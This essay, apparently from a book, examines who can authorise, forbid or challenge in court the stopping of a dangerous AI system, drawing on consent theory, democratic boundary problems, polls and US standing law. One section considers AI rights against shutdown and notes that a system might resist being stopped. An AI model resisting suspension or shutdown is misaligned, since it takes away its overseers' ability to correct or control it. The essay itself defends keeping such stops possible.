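Users sometimes have a right of their own at stake, such as freedom of speech. In 2024, the US Congress passed a law that would in effect ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it within 270 days. TikTok had more than 170 million American users, and some of them sued alongside the company. They argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects making videos, watching other people's and working with the publisher of their choice, and that the ban would stop them from doing these things.

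TikTok users lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The judges noted that the law regulated companies that distributed or maintained the app, not its users. They accepted that closing the app would burden users' speech "in a non-trivial way", but assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied to such a law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought it plainly did.

The decision then depended on how strictly the U.S. Supreme Court examined the law. American courts apply their strictest test to laws that single out speech for its content. This law aimed to stop China from collecting Americans' personal data, whatever they said in their videos, so the Court used a milder test. The law had to serve an important purpose without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but the government did not have to prove that no gentler measure would work. TikTok's lawyers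 argued that China was unlikely to use the app for spying, but the Court deferred to Congress's prediction. It also noted that the ban would end if ByteDance sold the app.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, added that if a user let TikTok read her phone's contact list, the app could collect details about people who had never agreed to share them. A warning might help users decide whether to take the risk, but it would not protect those other people.

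On this reasoning, users of an AI system could probably not defeat a stop that aimed to prevent accidents, even if they wrote with it every day. They would have a much better case if the government stopped the system because it disliked the answers. But the judges called their decision narrow and deferred to the government largely because a foreign adversary was involved, so users of an American developer's system might do better. In 2020, a group of TikTok users persuaded a court to block an earlier ban because the president had exceeded his legal powers. Three days after the 2025 ruling, President Trump issued an executive order delaying the ban it had upheld, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland*.

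### Whether the system itself could object

Some of GPT-4o's users thought the model was a victim too and begged OpenAI not to "kill" it. If an AI system could have claims of its own, an intervener would have to justify the stop to it as well as to its users.

One view is that an AI system has no claim against being stopped. On the interest theory of rights, only something with interests can have a claim, and a thing that feels nothing has no interests. Biological naturalists hold that only living brains, or something very like them, can produce experience. If both views are right, switching off an AI system does not wrong it. Computational functionalists think that the right kind of computation would be enough for experience, whatever the machine is made of. Under the will theory, a system that could make and keep promises might be able to hold and waive claims even if it felt nothing.

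Four well-known figures, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, have opposed rights for AI because such rights might make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. The lawyer Heather Alexander and the philosopher Jonathan Simon think this fear is mistaken. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), they ask what American law should do if later systems pass the usual tests of personhood. They do not claim rights for today's systems, which they think fail those tests.

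Some writers suppose that an AI person would have a basic right to go on existing, much like the human right to life. Deleting it would infringe that right, but suspending it would not, as long as someone saved its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and its current state so that it could resume where it left off. Suspension would infringe only its liberty, which the law already restricts when it quarantines people or commits them to hospital. A suspended system would lose less than a person in quarantine, who suffers boredom and grows older.

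In an emergency, a trusted monitoring system would suspend the dangerous one first, and a board of humans and AI persons would review the case afterwards. The suspended system usually could not attend, so an agent it had chosen in advance would speak for it. The board would have to give reasons and allow an appeal. It would also review the suspension at intervals, and the government would have to show each time why it should continue, because a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion. Alexander and Simon add that a system confident of being revived would have less reason to resist.

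The proposal answers the fear that rights would forbid an off-switch, but it does less to address how people might misuse those rights. A company that had lost its own argument against a stop could make it again in the system's name. It could also train the system to object and to choose an agent the company liked. A court would need a way to tell the system's own objection from its maker's, and nobody has one yet. Storage is a more ordinary problem. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but such a promise would not protect a suspended system whose maker went bankrupt.

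The possibility that a system has claims is a reason to suspend it rather than bomb it, and to save a copy before switching anything off, but for now it is no reason to leave a dangerous system running. These precautions are a small burden compared with the harm a stop prevents. They would be worth taking anyway for the translator and the hospital patients, because they want the system back once engineers have repaired it.

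## Whether the public can authorise or forbid a stop

Users and patients who object to a stop do so because of what they themselves would lose. A government that orders one usually claims to act for everybody, and it may point out that most people want AI to slow down. But the public cannot consent as a single patient can, because its members do not share one view. Some want the system stopped, some depend on it, and most have never heard of it.

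Groups like this still authorise people all the time. Suppose the owners of 100 flats agree that an elected committee may shut off the boiler if it leaks. The committee later does so, and an owner who voted against every committee member complains that she never agreed. The others can answer that she signed the building's rules when she bought her flat. By signing, she gave the committee this power over her, so it does not need her agreement each time.

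The owners could also vote to keep a leaking boiler running. That vote would deny the committee the right to shut it off, but the owners would still have a duty not to poison the people next door. A national majority's power to forbid a stop is limited in the same way. The majority can withhold the power to stop the system from its own regulator, but it cannot waive the farmer's claims against the company. In the lift cases, a majority's refusal did not prevent outsiders from defending the rest.

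### Whether citizens have agreed to anything

Hardly anyone has explicitly agreed to a state's authority the way the owner agreed to her building's rules. John Locke argued in 1689 that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory, even just by "travelling freely on the highway", tacitly consents to that government and must obey its laws while there. On this view, the translator authorised the regulator by living in its country.

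David Hume argued in 1748 that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave his country. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off, and who therefore does not consent to the captain's rule by staying.

Silence can count as consent under the right conditions. If a chairman proposes moving a meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and waits, the people who say nothing have agreed. Simmons uses a case like this to show what is missing from mere residence. The people at the meeting know they are being asked, have a set time to answer, and can object easily with little to lose. Nobody tells a citizen that staying in the country will count as consent, and if she objects by emigrating, she may lose her job and her friends.

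If living in a country did amount to consent, a developer could likewise argue that people who go on living in a society full of AI have tacitly accepted the danger. But they have even less chance to leave than Hume's peasant did, because they cannot move away from an accident that could strike anywhere.

### Refusals that it would be wrong to give

The American philosopher David Estlund looks for a kind of authority that does not depend on actual agreement. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines a flight attendant who takes charge after a plane crash and orders an uninjured passenger to help the wounded, but the passenger refuses to accept her authority. Estlund thinks this refusal is wrong and therefore has no force, so she has the same authority over him as if he had agreed. He calls this normative consent and compares it with the familiar idea that consent given under threat has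 no force.

Normative consent concerns what a person morally ought to accept, however much it burdens him, so it differs from the hypothetical consent that a company might attribute to the farmer.

Suppose the regulator shows the company good evidence for the estimate of 1 in 10,000 and asks it to accept an independent body's authority to suspend the system, but the company refuses. The company is endangering people who never agreed to the danger, and it has $3 billion of revenue at stake in deciding whether the danger is real. Refusing seems wrong, so on Estlund's view the refusal would not prevent the body from having authority. It would then matter less whether OpenAI agreed freely to delay GPT-5.6. If OpenAI ought to have accepted a fair test of its model, the government did not need its free consent. But pressuring OpenAI to agree could not give the government authority if the company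 had good reason to reject the way the government was choosing customers.

A citizen's refusal could be void for the same reason. Someone who rejects every public authority over dangerous technology leaves her neighbours without protection, which may be wrong. But the pacifist in the lift does nothing wrong by declining to be saved, and the translator does nothing wrong by giving up her own share of the protection, so their refusals are not void under this argument.

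An authority can make a general duty specific. One complaint about Estlund's argument is that it adds nothing, because the passenger already has a duty to help the wounded without anyone's authority. But without the attendant's instruction, he would have no duty to bandage one person rather than another. Similarly, the company already has a duty not to endanger people, and an authority can settle whether it must switch off its system on Monday or has until Friday.

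It is harder to say whose orders the company must follow. If three governments sent it incompatible instructions, it might have a duty to accept some authority but no duty to accept any particular one of the three. The flight attendant has training and a uniform, and nobody else on the plane claims her job. A regulator needs something comparable, such as a fair procedure for issuing its orders.

The argument is also dangerous, because whoever decides which refusals are wrong can dismiss every objection. A government could tell protesters that decent people would have agreed, and so count the protesters as having agreed. The company could use the same argument against the farmer. It could say that AI may save a great many lives and that refusing a risk of 1 in 80 million is selfish, so his refusal is void and the company may proceed as if he had said yes.

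The company's version fails even if the farmer is being selfish. The attendant wants to give the passenger a task, whereas the company wants permission to physically endanger the farmer. If a man wrongly refuses to give blood that would save his brother, doctors still may not hold him down and take it. The government's version is harder to dismiss, since governments do ask for authority. A government should at least have to convince someone independent that the refusal is wrong, and should not treat disagreement with it as proof.

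### Everyone affected, or everyone coerced

So far "the public" has meant the citizens of one country, but an AI system may also endanger people in other countries. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) introduces this problem with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which helps some countries and ruins the weather in others. Neither Texas nor the United States stops him. A country that stands to lose sends in soldiers, whom it calls climate peacekeepers.

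Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The idea goes back at least to Roman law, but it needs some limit. Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes a related criticism, that people who argue for global democracy fail to specify what is wrong with being affected. The wrong is easier to name in the AI case than in the suitors' case, because the company exposes people to a chance of death.

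Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, defends a very broad version of the all-affected principle. He would include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. This avoids having to assemble a different electorate for each decision, but it leads him to a worldwide vote on everything, at least as an ideal. He sees little harm in including people who have nothing at stake, since if they vote on their interests alone, they will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. That seems optimistic, since many people with nothing at stake might vote to close an American AI company because they dislike America. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's version is the only coherent one, but objects that it can no longer draw the boundaries of an electorate, which was the principle's purpose.

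In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) relies on a narrower principle, usually called the all-subjected principle. It holds that a state owes a democratic justification to everyone it coerces, because coercion subjects one person to another's will. Those people must be able to take part in the decision as free equals. Good reasons alone are not enough, since an enlightened autocrat could have them. Abizadeh concludes that a country may not decide alone to close its borders, because border guards use force on foreigners too.

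Suppose the AI company is in a country of 300 million people, and that country's regulator orders the company to suspend the system. Forty million of the system's 50 million users live abroad, and so does the farmer.

| Person | Does the decision affect her interests? | Does the order coerce her? |
|---|---|---|
| A manager at the company | Yes | Yes, she faces penalties |
| A user at home | Yes | Yes, she lives under the law behind the order |
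| A user abroad | Yes | Disputed |
| A bystander abroad, such as the farmer | Yes | No |
| An engineer abroad whom the law would punish for running a copy | Yes | Yes |

The user abroad is a hard case under Abizadeh's definition of coercion. A coercive threat has to reach the person it is aimed at and give her a reason not to do something, but the regulator threatens the company, not a user abroad such as a translator in Nairobi. A state can also coerce someone without a threat, by removing an option beforehand. Removing it by physical force against her counts as coercion, but Abizadeh leaves open whether other ways of removing an option do, and switching off a distant server is one of those.

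Under his definition, the way a government drafts a ban affects who is owed a say in it. He holds that a law coerces everyone who is liable to its penalties, including people who never wanted to break it. A Zambian with no plans to visit the United States is therefore subject to its border controls. If the home country made it a crime for anyone in the world to run a copy of the system, and could enforce that, it would owe the farmer a say after all. An order addressed only to the company would not create that duty.

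The choice of principle could decide the outcome. If the accident is equally likely to kill anyone, 3.75 of the 100 expected deaths would be in the home country. Suppose all the hospital patients live there, so both deaths the stop causes would be there too. The stop would prevent 50 deaths worldwide for each one it caused, but fewer than 2 at home. Citizens who counted only deaths in their own country, and thought a stop must prevent 20 deaths for each one it causes, would vote to keep the system running.

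The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 shows the same gap. It applied to foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad. When the government relaxed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had been making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), a justification addressed to Americans. The foreign nationals the order targeted had no vote in the matter, and those living in the United States were also subject to its other laws.

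Abizadeh's critics would exclude many of them. The political philosopher David Miller distinguishes coercing people from preventing them from doing something. On his view, a state that closes one option but leaves many others open does not force anyone to do anything in particular, so foreigners who could switch to another company's model were only prevented, not coerced. *DEMOCRATIC LEGITIMACY AND COERCIVELY ENFORCED BORDERS* proposes that a state owes a democratic say only to people who are subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. The June restrictions lasted less than three weeks, although nobody knew that when they began.

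Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) argue in *Enfranchising all subjected* that the all-subjected principle has serious difficulties even in its best form, and that it works better as part of the all-affected principle than as a rival to it. This seems right for a dangerous AI system. A user who loses a service and a bystander who might lose her life both have reason to be heard, and it would be odd to hear only the user because the state had acted on her and not on the bystander.

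Everyone can be heard without every vote counting equally. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects that person's interests. A hospital patient's risk of death from the stop is 8,000 times a bystander's risk from the accident. If each patient had 8,000 votes and each bystander had one, the 20,000 patients would have 160 million votes and the people at risk from the accident would have 8 billion. The stop would win by 50 to 1, the same ratio as the expected deaths.

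The result changes once ordinary convenience counts as an interest. Suppose the system is worth $100 a year to each user. A bystander's expected loss is 12.5 cents, so each user's vote would count 800 times as much as a bystander's, and 50 million users would have 40 billion votes, enough to outvote the bystanders 5 to 1. A vote weighted this way is in effect a cost-benefit calculation, and it would allow users to put other people's lives at risk for their own convenience. One way to avoid that is to count only fundamental interests, such as staying alive. Goodin also thinks that majorities should not decide some things, because the reasons for counting votes at all are reasons to protect the voters' lives and liberty.

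### What a poll can show

Polls reach people more easily than a world election would. In September 2026, AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey institute, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought it was developing too quickly, 8 per cent too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought it was too fast. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 63 per cent, from a February survey in which 16 per cent were not sure.

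These results are good evidence against a company's claim that the public has accepted what it is doing, but much weaker evidence that the public has authorised anyone to stop it. Someone who thinks the traffic in her street is too fast has not authorised a neighbour to dig up the road. She may want a speed camera instead, or may not want her neighbour to intervene at all.

Most American voters want a careful approach to AI, but they disagree about who should oversee it. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach over rapid development. Asked who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. Labow found that 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that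 63 per cent lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it.

People who worry about AI in general may still oppose a particular action against an AI company. In February 2026, the US government was in a dispute with Anthropic over the military's access to its models. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), published by the Washington think tank ITIF, reported that 47 per cent of survey respondents thought penalising Anthropic was government overreach, while 29 per cent thought it necessary for national security. The result shows that people's views of a particular order cannot be inferred from their views of AI. It does not show that Americans would oppose a stop, because the government was trying to loosen a company's restrictions rather than stop a dangerous system.

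Even if a pollster asked a better question, naming the system, the length of the suspension and the 2 expected deaths among patients, a 90 per cent majority in favour would not authorise the suspension. Respondents would understand that they were only giving an opinion, and no rule would give their answers effect. Similarly, a patient who tells a pollster that she would have an operation has not signed the consent form. If the same 90 per cent voted for a suspension in a binding referendum, they would know that they were using a power, and a rule would give their votes effect.

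Petitions have a similar limit. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that on 22 October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing AI vastly more capable than humans. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* says the prohibition should last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". The statement has 71,390 signatures, or about one for every 112,000 people in the world. Only the signatories authorised the organisers to use their names, and people who oppose the statement had no way to vote against it.

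Most arguments about stops assume that development goes on until somebody has the authority to end it, but the statement's demand for "strong public buy-in" would make development wait until the public approved. This suits a technology that endangers people who have not agreed to it. However, "strong public buy-in" could mean 60 per cent of Americans in a poll or a majority in every country, and even a very large majority could accept the danger only for its own members.

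The institute's own poll, reported in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The figure matches AP-NORC's, but the polls measured different opinions, since a person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to prohibit any of it. Only 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who did not support the status quo as an opponent of the race.

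### The case against asking the public more often

If polls cannot authorise a stop, governments could involve the public more directly in the decision. Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) opposes broader and deeper public participation in decisions about AI. He argues that such participation is not needed for legitimacy, duplicates existing governance, uses so many resources that it leads to injustice, and has moral blind spots of its own. He also thinks it is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to call for it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

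His worry about resources is especially strong in an emergency. If the regulator needed three months to hold a referendum, 25 people would be expected to die in the meantime. The people who take part may also be unrepresentative. Users of GPT-4o wrote tens of thousands of posts to save it, but a bystander with a 1 in 80 million chance of dying has little reason to attend a hearing.

Some of his other objections are less convincing when applied to stops. Participation cannot duplicate arrangements that do not exist, and Perez found that binding rules on stopping are rare. A company also owes strangers a justification for putting their lives at risk, though not for minor design choices. Like the owners of the flats, the public could vote once on who may order a stop and on what evidence, and leave emergencies to officials, which is close to what Himmelreich recommends. In *Don’t Give Up on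 Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight common arguments against democratising AI that they consider misconceptions. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks but warn against dismissing it too early.

Public participation can also be too limited to authorise anything. In 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked statements about making AI safe, in an exercise to which OpenAI had promised to respond. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that the organisers removed statements they could not act on, including one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". The participants favoured regulation and ranked a statement about dependence on poorly understood systems highest, but they had no chance to reject AI outright, so nobody could fairly cite the results as public consent to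 it.

People who live near planned data centres have made a similar complaint. According to *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), by the human rights institute IHRB, they often say that companies consult them without listening. The institute wants companies to treat them as "rights-holders" instead of "stakeholders" and recommends agreements that communities can enforce, which would give them claims against the company as well as a hearing.

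### People without a vote

Foreigners are the largest group with something at stake and no vote in the home country. Abizadeh does not think they all need an equal vote. He would give more say to people who lose a valuable option and the most to those left without enough good options. A Kenyan hospital that depends on an AI system would then have more say over stopping it than a Kenyan student who uses it for homework. Abizadeh allows that citizens might have the greatest say. Countries could set up joint institutions or jointly delegate the decision to one country.

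No such institution exists, but there are weaker forms of influence. Fung and Gray mention rules that oblige decision-makers to review how their decisions affect outsiders. A regulator could be required to estimate deaths abroad as well as at home, and could accept written comments from anywhere, as American agencies usually do when they make rules. Foreigners who opposed the June order had to find their own way to object. One petition, *Restore public access to Claude Fable 5*, asked the US government to rescind the order on the ground that the flaw behind it was narrow. Its signatories had no veto, but the government owed foreign users who had lost access an answer to that argument as much as it owed American users one.

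Foreign governments could speak for their own people, though not always faithfully. A government might defend a system because its secret police use it, or oppose one because a national company makes a competing system. People do not authorise such a government to give up their claims merely by living under it.

Children usually depend on their parents, and Goodin thinks this works fairly well because parents know their children and want them to flourish. He mentions proposals to give parents extra votes to cast for their children, but suspects that grandparents would be more impartial. Impartiality would matter if a mother's job depended on the AI system. She might use both her own vote and her son's to keep it running, although he faces the same risk and has no salary to lose.

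Guardians of this kind are no use to people who will live centuries from now. Goodin imagines everyone having two children every 30 years. After 300 years, or ten generations, each of us would have 1,024 descendants (he gives 256, the figure for eight generations), and each of them would have as many ancestors in our generation. Nobody can be expected to look after so many strangers, particularly when a thousand other people are equally responsible for each one. He therefore suggests a Commissioner for the Future, who could complain when the state neglected duties to later generations set out in law. The commissioner would act like an attorney general who sues on the public's behalf, but could not be voted out by the people the office serves.

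A commissioner would probably favour most temporary stops of dangerous systems. Bostrom's case for haste counts only people who are alive now. Someone born in 2300 would lose little if medical advances came two years later, but might never exist if an accident wiped out humanity. But a permanent ban could deprive her of AI's benefits for her whole life. Goodin insists that each generation must be free to make its own laws, so a commissioner should at least want later generations to be able to repeal the ban.

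Present majorities can still ignore a commissioner or abolish the office, though Goodin thinks they act undemocratically if they do. In 2001, Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations, who could comment on bills and ask for time to study them. When his term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint another.

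## Who can ask a court for a stop or contest one

Israel's commissioner could comment on a bill but could not block it. A court has more power, because it can order a company to switch off a system at the request of one person, even if everyone else has outvoted her. But the court must first agree to hear her case. In US federal courts, a judge will not consider whether she is right until she shows that she has legal standing.

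### Three things a plaintiff must show

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). American law requires federal agencies to ensure their projects do not threaten the survival of endangered species. In 1986 the government adopted a rule that this duty did not cover projects in foreign countries, and wildlife groups sued. Two of their members, Joyce Kelly and Amy Skilbred, gave evidence. Kelly had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt, where Americans were helping to overhaul the Aswan High Dam, and she hoped to return and see the crocodile. Skilbred had been to Sri Lanka and hoped to see elephants and leopards there one day. When a lawyer asked when she would go back, she said that there was a civil war and that she would not go the next year.

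The Court held that neither woman had standing. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion lists three requirements. A plaintiff must show an injury in fact, meaning a concrete harm that affects her personally and has either happened or is imminent. She must show causation, meaning that the harm comes from what the defendant did and not from the independent choice of someone outside the case. She must also show redressability, meaning that a ruling in her favour would probably prevent or repair the harm. At the start of a case she need only allege all three, but later she must support them with specific facts, and at trial she must prove them. Kelly and Skilbred did not meet the first requirement because they had no plans to travel, so their injury was not imminent.

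*What's Standing After Lujan* (1992), a law review article, argues that the *Lujan* opinion significantly changed the law and depends on a distinction between two kinds of plaintiff. If the government acts against you, there is "ordinarily little question" that you may sue. If you complain that it regulated someone else unlawfully, or failed to regulate them, "much more is needed", because your injury usually depends on what that person does next.

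This gives the AI company a large advantage over the people it endangers.

| Who sues | Injury | Causation | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, to cancel a stop | Lost revenue | The order itself | The court cancels the order |
| A hospital patient, to cancel a stop | A 1 in 10,000 chance of death | The company obeys the order | The company is willing to resume |
| The farmer, to make the company stop | A 1 in 80 million chance of death | The company runs the system | The court orders it to stop |
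| The farmer, to make the regulator act | A 1 in 80 million chance of death | The company, not the regulator, runs the system | The regulator might choose a milder measure |

The company only has to produce the order and its accounts to show that a stop harms it. The translator can point to the loss of a tool she uses every day, though a stop puts her in no danger. TikTok's users got a hearing for their speech claims, even though they lost. The farmer has a better case against the company than against the regulator, because the court then doesn't have to predict how a third party will react, but he still has to show that the risk to him is large enough.

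The imbalance may also affect what regulators do. They can expect the company to sue if they order a stop, but there may be nobody who can sue if they leave a dangerous system running. Regulators who want to avoid lawsuits then have a reason to do nothing, even when that is the worse mistake.

### Two men against the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Hawaii residents Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued to prevent the Large Hadron Collider from running. The collider is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets near Geneva that smashes beams of particles together. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) describes three ways the men thought it might destroy the earth. A runaway reaction could turn the planet into a single "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter. The earth could fall into a microscopic black hole. The collider could also create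 a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, and set off another runaway reaction. The men acknowledged that there were competing theories about what the collisions would do.

Wagner and Sancho sued CERN, the European organisation that had built the collider, and the American agencies that had helped pay for it. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to publish a study of the environmental effects before any "major Federal action". Despite their fears about the collider, Wagner and Sancho argued only that the agencies had to publish such a study before anyone switched it on.

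The government argued that the collider was safe and was not an American project. A CERN safety review had found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter. The United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9 per cent, and could attend meetings of CERN's council but not vote. CERN sent the first beams round the ring on 10 September 2008, while Judge Helen Gillmor was still considering her decision. She dismissed the case on 26 September, because such a small share of the money and so little control did not make it a major federal action. She did not rule on standing. She accepted that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics and that Congress had not passed an environmental law to bring it into court.

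Wagner appealed, and the Ninth Circuit rejected his case in a three-page decision, *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). By then the collider had been producing collisions for nine months. The judges held that an injury in fact requires "some credible threat of harm" and that speculative fear of future harm was not enough. Wagner had at most alleged that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". The judges added that he would have lost even if he had shown an injury. The US government did not control the collider, so its failure to write a study could not have caused "destruction of the earth". CERN did control it but had not been properly served with the court papers, so a ruling for Wagner would not have affected the collider.

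The decision is not a binding precedent, and its two grounds would affect a case about AI differently. Wagner could not show causation or redress because the machine was in Europe. A court can serve papers on an AI company in California and order it to stop. But the farmer would face the same problem as Wagner if the feared system were in a foreign government's laboratory and the suit were against an American agency that had paid for some of the chips.

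The ruling on injury is harder to apply. A fear can be speculative because there is no good evidence for it, or because good evidence shows that the event is unlikely. Wagner's fear was of the first kind. The farmer can cite the best available estimate, but it shows that the accident probably will not happen. The court in *Sancho* did not say whether a well-supported chance of 1 in 10,000 is a credible threat.

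A plaintiff may also have trouble getting evidence. Anyone could read the published physics that Wagner disputed, but the test results that would show an AI system to be dangerous are usually in the developer's files. A plaintiff can normally demand those files only once her case is under way, and she may need them to get that far.

### How a small risk became large enough

In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, looked at the numbers more closely and gave two different answers within six months. The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. A treaty banned it in developed countries from 2005, except for uses that the treaty's members agreed were critical. A rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed American companies to produce or import 16.8 million pounds more of it for such uses. The Natural Resources Defense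 Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that this was too much. Its expert expected the rule to cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer and 700 cataracts.

In March 2006, the D.C. Circuit denied the group standing in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The judges spread the 10 deaths over 293 million Americans and the 145 years that the expert's model covered, and got a risk of 1 in 4.2 billion per person per year. That figure is correct, but they also wrote that an American had a 1 in 21 million chance of getting non-fatal skin cancer from the rule "over the next 145 years". That is the chance in a single year. Dividing 2,000 cases by 293 million people gives about 1 in 146,500 for the whole period, so the judges understated the risk by a factor of 145.

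They changed their minds in August, after the EPA's own expert told them that it was not practical to express the risk year by year. Their second *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) uses lifetime risks of non-fatal skin cancer instead. An expert for the pesticide industry put this at 1 in 200,000 and the EPA put it at 1 in 129,000. The group had 490,274 members, and

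490,274 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 2.5, while 490,274 ÷ 129,000 ≈ 3.8.

The judges concluded that two to four of the group's members would develop cancer because of the rule, and that this was enough for standing. The group still lost because, according to FindLaw's *Natural Res. Def. Council v. Environmental Prot. Agency* (2006), the later agreements among the treaty's parties were not binding law, so the EPA could not have broken the law by departing from them.

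The judges seem to have relied on the size of the association's membership, which suggests that a club of 500 people facing the same danger might have lacked standing. This is slightly odd, because an association has standing only if at least one of its members could have sued alone. Each member's own risk was between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000, however many others had joined, and nobody could say which members would fall ill.

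The farmer's yearly risk of 1 in 80 million is 400 times smaller than the lifetime risk of 1 in 200,000. If the system ran for 50 years at the same level of danger, his risk would be 1 in 1.6 million, only 8 times smaller, and the harm he risks is death rather than a cancer that doctors can usually treat. An association would need 3.2 million members to expect two deaths among them over those 50 years.

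Even then, its case would differ from the NRDC's. Skin cancers occur largely independently, so even at the lower estimate there was a 91 per cent chance that at least one member would get one. The deaths from an AI accident would all come together or not at all. Over 50 years the chance of any accident is about 0.5 per cent, so even an association of everyone on earth could not say that any member would probably be harmed. The method is therefore much less useful against catastrophes than against pollution, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

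A court could avoid this result by weighing the size of the harm. In March the D.C. Circuit remarked that risk combines an event's probability with its impact, and that this might affect the assessment. In August it declined to say whether judges should use numbers at all. Several other appeals courts have suggested that any increase in risk is an injury, which the D.C. Circuit thought could not strictly be correct. A person whose chance of harm rises from 1 in 100 billion to 2 in 100 billion has hardly been injured, even though the chance has doubled.

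### Whether a shared risk can be anyone's injury

The company could also argue that a danger to all 8 billion people is no injury to any one of them, since *Lujan* requires a harm that affects the plaintiff in "a personal and individual way". But a harm shared by everyone can still be personal to each of them. If a ferry sinks and every passenger drowns, each has still lost their own life. *Lujan* excludes the abstract complaint of a citizen whose only stake is that the government obey the law.

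If people could not sue over a harm that everyone shared, a company could protect itself from lawsuits by endangering the whole world instead of one town. The Supreme Court gave much the same reason in 1973 for hearing people whose injuries many others shared, and in 1998 it allowed a group of voters to go to court for information about a lobbying organisation, even though every other voter lacked that information too. The farmer's difficulty is that his risk is small, not that others share it. If the accident threatened only one city of a million people, each resident's risk of 1 in 10,000 would be far higher than the risks the D.C. Circuit has accepted as sufficient.

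Recent cases about shared dangers have failed on causation and redress. In *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), 22 children and young adults challenged three executive orders that promoted fossil fuels. They said the orders would harm them by making climate change worse. On 2 June the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case and expressly left open whether they had suffered an injury. The plaintiffs could not show that the orders would cause agencies' later decisions, because agencies weigh many factors and could make the same decisions under other laws. For the same reason, blocking the orders might not reduce emissions.

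The judges also thought that no court had the power to grant what the plaintiffs wanted. An injunction would have put one trial judge, a member of the "unelected and politically unaccountable branch", in charge of national energy policy. The judge would have had to decide whether officials were secretly relying on the banned orders each time they made a new decision about coal or drilling, and the trial judge had predicted that these hearings would outlast everyone involved.

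*Lighthiser* is not a binding precedent either, but it follows two earlier rulings by the same court. Someone who challenged a presidential order to promote AI would probably lose in the same way. A request to suspend one system until engineers repair one fault is much simpler, because the company's own conduct causes the danger and a judge who ordered the suspension would not be setting national AI policy. She might still struggle to find out whether copies were running elsewhere.

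### Public nuisance and the right of a state to sue

Standing lets the farmer bring his case, but to win he must also show that the company has broken a law. He might rely on public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The usual examples are blocking a highway and polluting a river.

A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if she has a special injury, one that differs in kind from what everyone else suffers. The rule goes back to an English case of 1535, in which Justice Fitzherbert imagined a trench dug across a road. Everyone who has to go around it suffers the same inconvenience and must leave the matter to the king's officers, but a man who rides into it at night and is hurt may sue. In some cases he may also fill in the trench himself. The rule protects the person who dug the trench from many identical lawsuits.

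Here the fact that others share a harm does count against the plaintiff. Until the accident happens, the farmer has no special injury, just like a traveller who has to go round the trench. If the accident kills his daughter, he will have one, but too late to prevent her death. Someone who lives beside the data centre could sue over cooling fans that keep her awake, but not over the risk that the machines inside might kill a million people.

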